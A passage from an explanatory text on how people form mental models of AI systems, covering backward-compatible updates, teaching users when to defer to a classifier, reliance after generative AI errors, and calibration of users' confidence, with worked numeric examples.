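A user's mental model can go out of date even when the system improves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI that is 95 per cent accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may follow its bad advice.

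To measure how well an update preserves what users have learned, the researchers define a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version of Marvin is right about 80 objects in 100 and the new version is right about 85, including 72 of the original 80. Compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. A player who knew the old version perfectly will keep accepting Marvin's answers for the same 80 objects, which used to earn her $3.20. Now she gains 4 cents on each of 72 objects ($2.88) and loses 16 cents on each of the other 8 ($1.28). That leaves her $1.60, half of what she earned before, even though Marvin's accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points.

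If the new version had instead kept all 80 correct answers and added five more, she would still have earned $3.20. She could have raised this to $3.40 by learning which errors the new version had fixed.

The researchers tested this by updating Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Players did better after the update if it introduced no new errors, but if it introduced some, they did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80 per cent, because they had to learn the pattern again.

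Ordinary training doesn't prevent such errors. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay credit, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets produced better classifiers, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new classifier for hospital deaths got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right.

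Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · loss on cases the old version got right

The ordinary loss measures the new version's errors on all cases, and λ sets the extra weight given to errors on cases the old version got right. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but high compatibility required a larger drop.

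An update can also lower a user's fidelity by fixing mistakes she had learned to predict. If the officer knows that the classifier wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, she will keep predicting refusals after the developer corrects the error. Researchers should therefore record which version of a system people predicted and repeat the test after an update.

### Teaching people when to rely on a system

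Players learned about Marvin by losing money, but learning through losses would be a poor way to train doctors. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people when to rely on an AI before they used it for real.

Their learner model assumes that people compare a new case with the teaching examples they remember. Each example comes with a lesson, either to rely on the AI or to decide for oneself, and applies only to cases that are similar enough. If several examples apply, the more similar ones count for more:

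support for relying = total similarity to the "rely" examples / total similarity to all the examples that apply

Suppose the loan officer is considering an application from a seasonal hotel worker. It has a similarity of 0.9 to a fisherman's application, from which she learned to decide for herself, and 0.6 to an office clerk's, from which she learned to rely on the classifier. Support for relying on the classifier is 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4, so she decides for herself. If neither example were similar enough, she would fall back on her earlier habits, such as relying on the classifier whenever she felt unsure.

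The best way to use a system's error boundary depends on the person's accuracy as well as the system's. If the classifier is right about 60 per cent of seasonal workers and the officer is right about 75 per cent, she should make those decisions herself. A colleague who is right about only 50 per cent should rely on the classifier for them.

A program chooses the teaching examples one at a time, each time adding the example and surrounding group of similar cases that would most reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI. It can also require that the same lesson be right for most cases in that group.

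The researchers tried this with online workers who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. After answering each teaching question, the workers saw how they and the AI had done, along with features of the surrounding group of questions. They then wrote in their own words when to trust the AI. About half of those who were taught this way correctly identified where the AI tended to make mistakes, and their performance improved.

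This suggests that people can infer a mental model from examples and use it to make better decisions. It is weaker evidence that the teaching caused all of the improvement, because workers who found the pattern may have been more careful or able than those who didn't. Teaching can also backfire when people apply a lesson too widely, as seems to have happened in some subjects with Stringham and colleagues' lessons about GPT-3.5-turbo.

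### Errors can change beliefs more than use

The user of a generative system writes the instructions and may not know whether a failure is their own fault. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans a tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants predicted each result before seeing it and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction.

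Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write the prompts themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who bid at least that much used the tool and paid the drawn price, not their bid. Under these rules, people do best to bid exactly what an attempt is worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as before, an attempt would have been worth an average of 45, 35 and 25 cents, respectively. From one failure to five, bids therefore fell by 6 cents, while the value based on the tool's record fell by 20. Bids after a single failure may have been low because participants were cautious with their money or doubted their own prompts.

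Dreyfuss and Raux's findings suggest that failures on easy tasks should put people off AI more than failures on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16). Participants also reported how much they expected AI to help them, before and after the tasks. Easy failures lowered these expectations more than hard ones (p = 0.036), but the evidence is not strong because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

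If both results hold, people can change their beliefs about a system without changing how much they use it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on whether users can clearly see where a tool fails, even if its failures are unlike a person's. People rely on calculators, for example, because they know that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, both patterns of failure were probably about equally easy to notice. The researchers propose testing patterns that are harder to notice, like the scattered errors that Marvin's players struggled with.

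### Confidence and accuracy

Users also act on how confident they feel, and an explanation can change their confidence without making their predictions more accurate. The volunteers who read GPT-4's self-explanations became much more confident but predicted its answers only slightly better.

Psychologists have found a similar problem with everyday devices. People think they understand how a device works in more detail than they do, and often notice the gaps only when they try to explain it step by step. This is called the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent explanation of an AI system may likewise make users feel that they understand it until they have to predict what it will do.

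Other studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite show why researchers shouldn't measure confidence or trust instead of performance. Green and Chen found that people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

Researchers can measure confidence by asking people how likely they think each prediction is to be right. The average should match their accuracy, but to be useful, their confidence should also be higher for the predictions that are more likely to be right. Suppose Marvin is right about 14 of 20 objects. One player thinks Marvin has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each of them. Another gives Marvin a 90 per cent chance on ten objects, and Marvin is right about nine of those. She gives Marvin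 a 50 per cent chance on the other ten, and Marvin is right about five.

Both players' average confidence is 70 per cent, which matches how often Marvin is right. But accepting an answer is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right, so the first player computes every answer and earns nothing. The second accepts Marvin's answers for the ten objects she is more confident about. She gains 36 cents on the nine that Marvin gets right and loses 16 cents on the other, so she earns 20 cents.
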